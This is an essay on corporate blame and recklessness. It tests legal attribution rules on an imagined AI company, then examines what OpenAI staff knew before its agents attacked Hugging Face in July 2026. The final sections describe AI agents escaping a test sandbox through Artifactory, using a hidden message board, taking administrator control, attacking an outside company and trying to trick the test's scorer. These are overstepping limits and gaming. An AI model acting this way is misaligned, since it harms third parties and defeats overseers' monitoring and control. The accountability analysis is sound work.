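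Her view has the awkward consequence that, if an AI company's own models can't recognise new moral concerns, the company becomes less fit for blame as it hands them safety decisions once made by people who can.

The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela, in work with Pekka Mäkelä, didn't require guilt for responsibility. On their account, a company, unlike a person, has only the states of mind that people, mainly its own members, ascribe to it. The members propose what the company should believe or aim at, accept some of these proposals together and act on them. Tuomela and Mäkelä compare the resulting attitudes to those an actor takes on in a play. They think such attitudes are enough for responsibility if the company's actions show what it values.

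One objection to comparing a company with a fictional character is that Macbeth is a murderer, but nobody arrests him. A defender can reply that the actor only pretends to kill Duncan, whereas employees who act on the intentions ascribed to their company really do release a model. A more serious worry is that members could ascribe only flattering attitudes to their company, such as putting safety first. Tuomela and Mäkelä can cite the company's actions in response, but outsiders may disagree about which values those actions show.

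On this view, the apology is the company's if the chief executive has the authority to speak for it and its members treat her words as its position when they work, rather than as publicity. Tuomela and Mäkelä also note that the owners of an ordinary business, not its staff, ultimately settle its aims. A promise of reform therefore means little until the owners, or a board acting for them, accept what it will cost.

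### Answering the people who complain

In *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm argue that corporate moral agency lies in how a company receives and answers outsiders' complaints. They begin with the case of David Dao, who was seriously injured when he was dragged off a United Airlines flight on 9 April 2017. The airline at first blamed him, which made people angrier, and a communications specialist described its later apology as "through-gritted-teeth". Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm keep the term "moral agent" but define it through relationships, and they don't claim that any existing company qualifies.

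On this view, there are three conditions for blaming a company. Outsiders must be able to feel attitudes such as resentment towards it, and to start a dialogue with it by expressing those attitudes. The company must also be able to recognise outsiders' authority to make demands on it.

The idea of authority comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Suppose Jane tells John that he is harassing her. He might stop because he thinks harassment is bad in general, or because her complaint could cost him his job. If he stops only for these reasons, he doesn't recognise that Jane herself is entitled to demand that he stop. Likewise, a company that listens to injured people only when they threaten its reputation doesn't recognise their authority.

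These conditions suggest several tests for the AI company's apology. The people at risk need somewhere to complain, including the many who are neither customers nor shareholders. Morrison and colleagues say that hiring someone to read social media isn't enough unless that person has to pass complaints on to the people who decide. The company must also be able to explain itself, make amends and commit to change, which it can't do if its policy is always to deny liability.

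Shoemaker worries that nobody can be sure an apology is sincere if there is no feeling behind it. Morrison and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure of another person's sincerity either, so we can only ask for a credible signal. They suggest that Coca-Cola gave one in 2015, when its chief executive responded to criticism of its approach to obesity research by admitting fault and promising more openness. But the AI company's promise to inform its directors is a weak signal because outsiders can't check whether the company keeps it. The promise would be more credible if outside evaluators also received the test results and could publish them.

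The relational account has a strange implication for some of the worst organisations. Morrison and colleagues imagine a charity that runs schools and learns that a staff member has sexually abused children. It covers up the abuse because its culture lets it see the victims only as a threat to its mission. They conclude that the charity isn't a moral agent because it can't recognise the children's authority. Most people would blame the charity more for this inability. De Haan could avoid this result because he thinks a bad culture leaves an organisation's moral capacity intact. Morrison and colleagues reply instead that the charity still wouldn't escape punishment, because punishment doesn't require moral agency.

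### Blame as a way to prevent harm

People scold dogs to change their behaviour without supposing that dogs understand right and wrong. Morrison and colleagues think courts usually punish companies in a similar way, to change how they work and what their managers have reason to do. A legal instrumentalist goes further and treats a company as responsible whenever doing so prevents harm at the least cost. The instrumentalist doesn't have to decide whether the company is an agent at all.

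The philosopher J. J. C. Smart defended a similar view of blaming people in 1961. A teacher has reason to scold a pupil who neglects his homework out of laziness, but not one who can't understand it, because scolding will make only the lazy pupil work harder. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

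Suppose comparing test results across teams would prevent $20 million of expected harm a year. The AI company could do this for $2 million, while outside inspectors would need $10 million because they would first have to learn how its systems work. An instrumentalist would therefore hold the company responsible for making the comparison. They would also blame its managers if the threat of blame made them more careful, but not if it led them to hide bad results.

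The instrumentalist would judge the apology by its effects. A heartfelt apology that calms the public but changes nothing may be worse than silence, because it removes the pressure for reform. A cynical one is welcome if it commits the company to changes it can't easily undo. This approach addresses the victims' wish that nobody else suffer as they did, but not their wish for the company to admit that it wronged them.

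Instrumentalism may also recommend blaming the innocent. If a careful company has an unforeseeable disaster, blaming it might frighten the whole industry into taking more care. An instrumentalist can answer that companies have less reason to be careful if care doesn't protect them from blame. But rivals would conclude this only if they knew the company had been careful. If only the investigators knew, blaming the company might still have the best effects.

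### Blame that makes a company more responsible

Parents sometimes let a teenage son hold a party and tell him he will answer for any damage his friends do. They know he may not be able to control his friends, but they treat him as if he could because this may help him learn. Pettit thinks people can help groups become responsible in the same way. Outsiders who blame a nation for what its government does give its citizens a reason to keep the government in check, and blaming a company as a whole gives its shareholders a reason to watch the board more closely.

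When its chief executive apologises, an AI company may have no procedure for combining its teams' warnings, and the apology may be only for show. If outsiders keep demanding to know why nobody combined the warnings, the company may create such a procedure, become better able to judge its next model, and so come to live up to its apology.

Tinnevelt (2009) points out limits to this method in *Collective Responsibility, National Peoples, and the International Order*. Holding a three-year-old responsible for wetting his pants may help to train him, but holding him responsible for being unable to read is senseless. Blaming a small child for what happens to a sibling may even make him less willing to take responsibility. Tinnevelt is discussing nations whose citizens have little power over their governments, but the point applies to companies too. An AI company can learn to combine its own warnings,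 but blaming it for a rival's release would teach it little.

Pettit's argument justifies blame by its effects, as instrumentalism does, but it fits better with the view that companies can be full moral agents. Blaming a company, on this argument, is like blaming a son in the hope that he will become a responsible adult, which nobody expects of a dog they are training. The argument is therefore of little use to anyone who thinks companies can never be moral agents. It also doesn't show that they already are, which Pettit argues separately. It is most useful for a young company whose procedures don't yet meet his conditions.

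### Whether useful blame is deserved

Blaming someone normally implies that they deserve it, whether or not the blame will do good. Darwall calls usefulness the wrong kind of reason for blame. Nobody can come to believe in God just by thinking that the belief would be desirable. Similarly, a person who acts resentful only to make a company behave better doesn't really resent it. Instrumentalist blame may therefore sound like ordinary blame without expressing any view about what the company deserves.

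One reply separates the reasons for having a practice from the reasons for acts within it, as the philosopher John Rawls did for punishment in 1955. A referee awards a penalty because a player committed a foul, even though the rule against fouls exists to make football a better game. People could likewise have a practice of blaming companies because it prevents harm, but follow a rule of blaming only those that took unreasonable risks. The rule would protect careful companies from blame, and careless ones would deserve it in the sense that a player who fouls deserves a penalty.

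A critic may object that this isn't moral desert. One possible reply comes from Smiley, who argues in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs* that even a person's blameworthiness makes sense only in relation to some practice of blame. But she also warns that people aren't right to blame groups just because they habitually do so. Rawls's distinction therefore helps only if the practice has a good standard for deciding which companies to blame.

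Whether a company deserves blame matters most when the charge is recklessness. Recklessness depends on what the company was aware of and whether it had good enough reason to take the risk, and blaming it afterwards can't change either, however much good the blame does. Hormio and Tuomela can make sense of the charge because they think a company can take a position on how much risk others should bear. On the relational account, complaints can also be evidence of awareness, since a company whose directors discussed a warning can't claim that nobody warned it. A pure instrumentalist can use "reckless" only as a label for conduct that calls for a heavier penalty.

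What a company deserves matters more to how severely a court may punish it than to whether the court may punish it at all. Suppose a billion-dollar fine for a minor oversight would frighten other companies into taking care. An instrumentalist could object to the fine if it did more harm than it prevented, but not because it was more than the company deserved.

The usefulness of blaming a company doesn't remove anyone's protection against harm either. If treating a peaceful man as an attacker would make a town safer, he would still have a claim not to be knocked down. A company may have no such claim, since List thinks it doesn't matter for its own sake, but its employees and investors do, and they keep their claims whatever the reason for blaming the company. Anyone who wants to halt its work must still show that the danger is serious enough to justify the harm to these people.

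## What would make a company reckless

Philosophers' sharpest disagreement about corporate culpability is over recklessness, because a reckless company must have been aware of the risk it took. On Pettit's account, a company is aware of a danger when its procedures have produced the judgment that the danger exists. Individualists reply that only people are aware of anything, so a company can't be reckless if nobody in it was.

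Courts have to decide cases while this dispute goes on. They use attribution rules, which determine whose acts and states of mind count as the company's, and each rule amounts to an answer to the philosophers' question. The rules are easiest to compare using the imagined AI company whose three safety teams each had a warning too weak to report, though together the warnings showed that a new model was probably dangerous. Suppose the company released the model and people died, although everyone there, including the directors, had acted in good faith.

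### Rules that need a guilty person

The ferry company escaped conviction under the directing-mind rule, which treats a company's state of mind as that of the few people senior enough to embody it. The leading case is the House of Lords' decision in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price when only full-price packets were on the shelves, and the store manager had failed to notice. Tesco had a defence if the mistake was another person's and the company itself had taken proper care. The judges found Tesco not guilty, holding that the manager was "another person" because he only carried out a system the directors had set up.

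This rule favours large companies. The law treats the owner of a corner shop as the shop itself, so the shop is reckless if the owner is. But the directors of a supermarket chain are too removed from its stores to know what happens in them. The directors of the imagined AI company never heard about the warnings, so under this rule neither they nor the company was reckless.

American federal courts use a broader rule called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". A company is guilty if any employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1909, in a case about a railway whose managers had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The employee's rank doesn't matter, and orders to obey the law may not help the company. Hilton Hotels was convicted because a purchasing agent had threatened a supplier,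 although his superiors had told him not to, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 1972.

A company can therefore be guilty under the American rule even when it hardly seems at fault. But in the imagined company no employee was reckless, so there is no recklessness to attribute to it.

Britain has moved some way towards the American rule. HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains that, from December 2023, a company was guilty of certain economic crimes if a senior manager committed them. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to every offence from 29 June 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), whether someone is a senior manager depends on their real influence over decisions, not their title. Hargreaves's *Section 250* (2026)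 notes that having reasonable procedures to prevent the crime is not a defence.

The change makes it easier to connect a guilty manager to the company, but prosecutors still have to find a guilty manager, which they couldn't do in the ferry trial.

### Adding up what employees know

A court can treat a company as knowing everything its employees know between them, so that it doesn't have to find one guilty person. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, approved a jury instruction along these lines in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). The law required the bank to report cash transactions above $10,000, and it hadn't reported 31 withdrawals by a customer called James McDonough. Each time, he had withdrawn more than $10,000 by cashing several smaller cheques at once, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*

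The judges reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their staff, and could avoid the law if courts considered what each employee knew separately. A teller might know about the cheques while someone in another office knows about the duty to report them. But convicting the bank may not have required combining its employees' knowledge. A commentary on Mondaq (2010) argues that one manager knew enough by himself.

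The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected pooling employees' knowledge in a civil fraud case. Science Applications International Corporation had a contract to give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission unbiased advice about recycling radioactive material, but didn't disclose that it also worked for companies with an interest in that advice. The trial judge told the jury to combine what all the employees knew. The appeals court objected that the jury could then find that the company had knowingly deceived the agency even if no employee had known about both sets of contracts and the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts of interest. It called this "negligence or mistake by another name" and set aside the fraud verdict.

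The D.C. Circuit also allows a jury to infer that a company deliberately avoided the truth, or recklessly disregarded it, if the company's structure keeps it from learning the truth. This would cover an executive who arranges not to hear bad news. But the court also equated reckless disregard with "aggravated gross negligence", a very serious failure to take care that doesn't require awareness of the risk. On that definition, a badly organised company could be legally reckless without being reckless in the philosophers' sense.

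### Faults in management and culture

Under the UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way its activities are managed or organised causes a death and falls far below what could reasonably be expected of it. The way senior managers ran or organised the work must be a substantial element in the failure. The jury can consider several managers' conduct together, and may take into account attitudes and accepted practices that encouraged the failure. Prosecutors don't have to show that any particular manager was guilty of manslaughter, or that anyone knew of the danger.

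The offence under this Act is a form of gross negligence. A jury could convict the imagined AI company if its failure to combine the teams' warnings was gross. The prosecution must show that senior managers organised the work very badly, which would be hard if they had all done what their jobs could fairly demand. But a group of managers can organise work badly even when each one runs her own part of it well.

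Australia's Criminal Code comes closer to finding a guilty mind in the company. Under section 12.3, prosecutors can prove that a company was reckless by showing that its culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the crime, or that the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. "Culture" covers any attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company or the relevant part of it.

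The imagined company's limit on what the teams reported is a rule, and it led to the release, so it might count as culture. If the release broke a law against recklessly endangering life, the company could be guilty even though nobody in it was. But the next section of the Code, on negligence, fits the facts much better. It allows a court to consider the conduct of many employees together, and the possible evidence of negligence it lists includes inadequate systems for getting information to the right people, which is almost exactly what went wrong at this company.

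The kind of culture the prosecutor proves also matters. If a whole department has for years skipped a safety test that everyone knows is important, the habit looks like a standing decision to take the risk. Calling a company reckless merely because it failed to build a better culture overstates its neglect.

### Reading a state of mind off a system

The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant has argued that a company shows what it intends in the systems it adopts and runs. A court can examine how those systems work and what they are for, without looking for a person who had the intention. Two of the seven judges drew on her account when the High Court of Australia decided *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024).

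The company in that case ran Captain Cook College, which sold online courses to students with government loans. It paid recruiting agents a commission for each student who stayed past an early deadline, when the student became liable for the debt. The college had two safeguards: its staff phoned applicants when the agent wasn't there, and it withdrew students who weren't taking part and couldn't be reached. In September 2015, with enrolments falling and agents complaining, it abolished both. Its income from the loans rose from 326,125 Australian dollars in August to about 18.9 million in December. The share of students who stayed past the deadline but never completed a unit rose from 82 to 99 per cent.

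The college argued that it hadn't intended agents to mislead anyone or sign up unsuitable students. Justice James Edelman replied that people can intend something they don't want. A man who boards a plane to Manchester to escape his pursuers intends to go to Manchester, even if he doesn't want to be there. The college's new system made money by enrolling unsuitable students, so the college intended to enrol them. The regulator didn't have to prove that any individual intended this. Edelman compared this to Australian football, in which a team can score when its opponents put the ball through the goal.

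These remarks go further than the facts required. The case was a civil one about unfair business conduct, and the college's key staff knew about both dangers. One manager had written to the chief executive urging him to keep the checks. Bant (2024), in *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, thinks the two judges' reasoning extends to criminal law, but the High Court didn't have to apply it to a company whose staff were all blameless.

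A company's systems may also show what it knew. A shopkeeper who fits a burglar alarm knows about the risk of theft, and he can't claim otherwise if he switches the alarm off to save electricity. If the imagined AI company had once employed someone to compare the teams' warnings and then abolished the job to release models faster, it would look much like the college. But it never had such a person. It set its reporting limit to spare the directors many trivial reports, and nobody noticed that the limit could also hide a serious danger, so the company looks careless rather than reckless.

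The table shows what each test implies for the imagined company, assuming that the other elements of an offence are present.

| Test | What the prosecutor must show | Result for the imagined company |
|---|---|---|
| Directing mind | Someone who embodies the company was reckless | Not reckless |
| Any employee's acts | An employee was reckless in the course of the job | Not reckless |
| UK senior-manager rule | A senior manager committed the offence | Not reckless |
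| Pooled knowledge | The employees' knowledge, put together, reveals the danger | Aware, and so perhaps reckless |
| UK corporate manslaughter | Senior management's organisation of the work was a substantial part of a gross failure that caused a death | Perhaps guilty, but of gross negligence |
| Australian corporate culture | The culture led to the offence, or the company failed to maintain a law-abiding one | Perhaps reckless |
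| Systems | The company's system shows a choice to run the risk | Probably not reckless |

The tests under which this company might be reckless don't require anyone to have judged how dangerous the model was. Whether those tests are right depends on what it takes for a company to be aware of a risk.

### When a company is aware of a risk

A company that has published warnings about AI in general can't easily claim that it had no reason to test a model, and if it avoids testing, it may be wilfully blind. Those warnings, like its executives' warnings, don't show that it knew a particular model was dangerous. If the company has also published a limit on acceptable risk, that limit is evidence of what it considered too dangerous.

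Internal files are better evidence about a particular model, and the Florida prosecutors investigating OpenAI have demanded internal policies and training materials, according to Mondaq. But treating a company as aware of everything in its files would be too strict. Suppose one analyst had all three teams' reports on her desk and failed to see what they implied together. She might be bad at her job, but nobody would say she consciously took the risk. A court that pools the teams' knowledge assumes the company drew the conclusion she missed, though it wouldn't assume this about a person who knew the same facts.

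Pooling employees' knowledge is fairer when the conclusion is obvious. Anyone who knew about both McDonough's cheques and the reporting law would have seen at once that the bank had to file a report. By contrast, combining the results of three safety tests takes some statistics and an understanding of how the tests are related.

The clearest case is when a person responsible for judging the danger, who need not be a director, has read the warning and accepted it. If the company appoints a head of safety to judge such risks for it, her considered judgment is the company's. The same isn't true of a catering manager who receives the warning by mistake. Pettit's account supports this, since he holds that a group can form a judgment through an official it has authorised.

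Someone who assesses a risk for a company may have no say in whether the company takes it. Suppose an assessor estimates an 8 per cent chance that a new model will kill many people. She records the figure accurately and reasonably assumes that others will weigh it before any release. The release manager's screen shows only that the risk is below the company's limit of 10 per cent, so he approves the release. The committee that set the limit years earlier was thinking of models that could, at worst, leak customers' data.

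The assessor knew about the danger but didn't take the risk, and the manager took it without knowing how serious the harm could be. On Pettit's view, the company both knew about the danger and took the risk. This differs from the case of the three warnings because here somebody finished the assessment on the company's behalf. The procedure then worked as designed and led to a release despite a recorded 8 per cent chance of mass death.

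An individualist can object that one person's knowledge and another's action don't add up to guilt. If a driver runs a red light that only the passenger saw, nobody has knowingly run it. A defender of corporate agency would answer that a company is a single agent, unlike a driver and a passenger. This is the disagreement about group agents again, and the example can't settle it, but it does show what corporate recklessness would be if it exists.

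There may well be an employee who should have updated the limit, but if she simply forgot, she was only negligent. The company could still be reckless, which is more serious than negligence.

### How large a risk is substantial

The law doesn't specify how likely harm must be for taking a risk to count as reckless. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced the criminal law of many American states, requires a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk and leaves the jury to decide what that means. English law has not required the risk to be "substantial" since 2003, when the House of Lords ruled on two boys who had set fire to newspapers behind a shop. The accused need only have been aware of a risk that was unreasonable to take in the circumstances he knew about. A man who points a gun at a stranger for fun, for example, is reckless even if only one of its hundred chambers is loaded.

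Britain's Health and Safety Executive offered a more specific threshold in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggesting that an accident killing 50 people or more should count as intolerable if its probability exceeds one in 5,000 (0.02 per cent) a year. The assessor's figure of 8 per cent for a single release is 400 times as high. The guideline concerns industrial sites and doesn't bind criminal courts, but it suggests that even a very unlikely disaster can be too great a risk for a business to impose on the public.

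Uncertainty about the chance of harm makes it harder to prove that the risk was substantial, but it doesn't make the risk small. The AI company can say that its 8 per cent is little more than a guess, whereas an engineer can calculate how often a tank of chlorine will leak. The company still used that guess when it decided that the model was below its limit, so it would be odd to treat the figure as too vague to count as awareness of the danger.

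### The claim that a rival would build it anyway

A company may admit that it knowingly took a large risk but argue that the risk was justified because a less careful rival would have built the same system. This argument is strongest in a case like surgery. If an incompetent surgeon is about to perform an operation that nobody can prevent, a better surgeon who takes over isn't reckless, because the risk to the patient, though still serious, is smaller than it was. Likewise, an AI company should have to answer only for the difference it makes, not for danger that would exist without it.

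The comparison with a surgeon holds only if someone else will build the system whatever the company does, and the company is more careful than that rival. The company must also replace the rival or make it safer. If it does neither, it makes things worse, as a second surgeon would by operating on the same patient in addition to the first.

This last condition is demanding. Suppose that two rivals will each build a system with an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. A third, equally risky system raises that to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3 per cent. To leave the public no worse off, the third company would have to cut its rivals' combined risk nearly in half, from 9.75 to 5 per cent. A more careful company would need to achieve less, but even with good intentions and a better safety team, it would still have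 to reduce its rivals' risk enough to offset whatever risk it added.

Critics reply that every competitor can make the same claim. Each company says the others will go ahead, and goes ahead partly for that reason. If none of them found the argument convincing, there might be no race. They also can't all be the most careful, so at least some of them must be wrong about themselves, and each has a motive to believe that the others are the ones who are wrong.

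The reply doesn't refute the claim. When a crowd panics, each person has a good reason to run, although everyone would be safer walking. One of the companies may be the most careful, and the public might be worse off if it stayed out. But because its rivals sincerely say the same, its sincerity is very weak evidence for the claim. It needs evidence that outsiders can check, such as test results or proof that rivals have copied its precautions.

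A company that uses the AI race to excuse its conduct also has a duty to help end the race if it can. Someone who says he has to speed because everyone else does shouldn't oppose speed cameras. Similarly, an AI company's excuse is stronger if it supports enforceable limits on all AI companies, and much weaker if it lobbies against them.

Even if sound, the argument justifies only the risks that the race makes necessary. It might justify building a dangerous model, but it wouldn't excuse the imagined company's failure to compare three reports, which might have taken an afternoon. If the company could have removed much of the danger without falling behind, that part of the risk was unjustified, whatever its rivals were doing.

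### Recklessness without a reckless employee

Under the directing-mind rule, the American rule and the new British rule, a company can't be reckless unless one of its people was. Pooling employees' knowledge can make it reckless when none of them was, but only because a court treats scattered facts as if someone had drawn the conclusion from them. This usually means treating negligence as recklessness. The Australian provision on culture also does this when prosecutors rely only on the company's failure to create a better culture. The 2007 Act is more straightforward because it punishes gross negligence without treating it as a guilty mind.

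Inferring a company's state of mind from its systems is the most promising way to find recklessness that belongs to the company alone. The Australian provision is as promising when the company's culture amounts to a settled practice of accepting a known danger. In both cases, the court needs evidence that the company had recognized the risk, such as an official assessment or a safeguard it later removed, and that its rules or practices led it to go ahead anyway. Rich defends a similar idea, which she calls corporate structural recklessness. She criticizes lawmakers who doubt that companies are moral agents for turning crimes of guilty intent into something weaker when the accused is a company.

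By this standard, the company that had three warnings but never combined them was negligent, perhaps grossly so. The company that recorded an 8 per cent chance of mass death and released its model under an outdated limit was reckless, if a company can be an agent and the race with its rivals didn't justify the risk.

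## What OpenAI and its staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Whether they acted in good faith has to be judged from the evidence, unlike in the imagined companies, where everyone's good faith was stipulated.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It relied on a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out through flaws in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software.

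### From the first escape to the public reports

Most of the evidence about the staff comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The table follows its timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access |
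| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, who were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 4 to 6 July | The agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it crash | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control. They took the program offline, blocked the known routes and installed a rebuilt version |
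| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | The leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped that the message board existed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | No alert led anyone to stop them |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't know |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask about its own data |
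| 19 to 21 July | A monitoring tool flagged new activity | Staff stopped the tests, found evidence on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were the attackers, and told the public the next day |

A team at OpenAI had seen agents on the internet more than six weeks before the attack, and two weeks before it, the on-call staff let a test continue. The monitoring systems also failed to alert the researchers who were running the test (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

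OpenAI concluded that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". This means an earlier response was possible, but it leaves open whether anyone did wrong. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported instead that the signals "should" have triggered an earlier response. That would be close to admitting fault, and OpenAI didn't go that far.

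The report doesn't name the team that noticed the escape in May, and its account of that day doesn't mention whether the team told anyone. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* says more bluntly that teams "failed to raise alarms". The closest OpenAI comes to an explanation is its remark that agents can behave in new ways that don't fit its usual categories of safety and security incident, so several specialist teams may have to work together to recognise them.

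That would make sense if the people who saw the escape worked on training. Models often find ways to earn a reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. A researcher who saw an agent escape onto the internet to get a missing file might have treated it as more cheating to train away, whereas a security officer would have seen a breach. But this is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed what jobs these people had.

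The timeline may also be incomplete. In September a German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts as early as 13 May and sent oddly formatted files to the site, apparently to look for weaknesses. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event, but the researchers who had looked at the evidence thought it went beyond the report. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) says that by early October the company had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity.

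### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI also invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. The three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

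They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks that were impossible to do properly.

The investigation covered much less of what the staff did. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the escapes during training in May, the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's handling of the incident. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims, so OpenAI is the only source for who noticed what in May and June.

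METR disclosed other limits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, though METR says that, apart from the gaps it points out, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also acknowledged that it made some drafting decisions partly because it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

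Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more. The article, which appeared in The Indian Express as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, also describes how the three researchers relied on AI models to read the transcripts because they were short of time. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found these models "very credulous" about what the agents claimed.

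As a result, the public knows more about why an agent joined the attack than about why a person let the test run on 27 June. OpenAI's account of that decision includes the advice but not the reasons for it. The published evidence doesn't show whether the staff acted in good faith. They may have thought carefully and made a reasonable mistake, or they may have rushed and hoped nothing would go wrong.

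### Warnings about monitoring and pressure to release

In late September, the New York Times reported on warnings from two OpenAI employees, in an article that also ran as DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the attack, the employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. According to the Times, which saw the messages, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said that no extra security followed.

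OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. In the remarks the Times quoted, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange of emails.

In a report a month earlier, OpenAI explained that it had used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but mostly for models that helped its own programmers, not in research tests. It has since extended this monitoring, and estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If that is right, the better monitoring of tests that the two employees wanted might have prevented the attack.

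However, OpenAI made this estimate itself, when it already knew what to look for. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the safeguards the company added after July were also inadequate, and agents got out again in September. It's also unclear whether the emails contained reports that agents were escaping from tests, or only complaints that the tests needed more monitoring.

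Reuters had reported other early signs in July. In its story, published by The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, three sources described odd behaviour before the attack, including notes in OpenAI's systems that explained how agents could free themselves from the company's restrictions. One source said earlier tests had found cases of disconnected monitoring systems. OpenAI said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them when Reuters asked. If staff had read and understood those notes by early July, they knew more than the company's report suggests.

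### What the company knew when its staff are taken together

Newspapers described the same facts in opposite ways. Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI "knew as far back as late May" that its models were getting onto the internet. The New York Times article on the investigators said that the agents had hacked for two months without anyone realising what they were doing. The first treats what one team observed as the company's knowledge. The second suggests that nobody had noticed anything, although some people had noticed part of what the agents were doing.

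By 6 July, OpenAI's staff collectively knew that agents had reached the internet without permission, were passing messages to one another, and could take control of the program that stood between them and the outside world. The leaders in charge of responding to incidents had missed the message-passing, or at least its significance. OpenAI's report doesn't make clear whether they had heard about the internet access.

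OpenAI's situation resembles that of the imagined company whose three safety teams never compared their warnings, but it is worse in one way, because each fact at OpenAI was alarming by itself. It takes no calculation to see that agents that have escaped before, can share what they learn and have just taken over the gate will probably try to escape again. In this respect, OpenAI is closer to the bank that failed to report its customer's withdrawals.

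However, the facts made obvious only the danger of another escape, not that hundreds of agents would attack another company. A defender of pooling could reply that an escape was dangerous enough, because the agents were expert hackers without their usual safeguards. On this view, OpenAI didn't need to predict whom they would attack, just as a zoo that knows its tiger can open the cage doesn't need to predict whom it will bite.

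OpenAI's planned reforms also support the view that the company was at fault. It is drawing up rules on which behaviour staff must report, which teams must join the response and who may stop a test, so in June these rules were either missing or not clear enough. This evidence should be treated with some caution, because careful companies also tighten their rules after an accident. American courts usually don't let a plaintiff use later repairs to prove negligence, partly because that would discourage repairs.

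Whether OpenAI was reckless or merely disorganised depends heavily on the advice of 27 June. OpenAI had given its on-call staff the job of assessing such alerts, so on Pettit's account their considered judgment could count as the company's. The published sentence is consistent with two possibilities. The staff may have concluded that the activity was harmless, in which case the company had the facts and misread them, which would be negligent at worst. Or they may have recognised a serious danger and decided that the test was worth it, in which case the company knowingly took the risk.

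### Whether particular people were at fault

A sceptic about good faith would say that this case doesn't need a theory of group agents, and would instead ask what each person involved was thinking. Somebody saw the AI agents on the internet in May, and somebody advised against stopping the test in June. On 7 July, two days after responders discovered that agents controlled Artifactory, tests started again, presumably because somebody allowed it.

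The on-call staff may be less to blame than they seem, even though they had traced the alert to its source and knew about the message board. Hacking agents normally scan networks, so the alert may not have seemed alarming. The staff also might not have known about the escape in May. If their instructions told them to stop a test only when it threatened OpenAI's other work, they may have done exactly what the company asked. In that case, the fault would lie with whoever wrote the instructions, or with the company.

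The people who allowed the tests to resume had more information and probably more time. They knew that agents had found a way to make themselves administrators, which is hard to mistake for ordinary behaviour in a test. However, responders had just closed every route they knew of. One might fairly ask them whether anyone looked for other routes, or asked what the agents had been using Artifactory for.

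If the Times describes the emails correctly, an executive was told that tests lacked proper monitoring and answered that the release date came first. She can't now say that nobody warned her. She might still have a defence, because executives hear many requests for more time and money, and some are mistaken. But she would have to show that she considered this request on its merits, and her reply was about the schedule.

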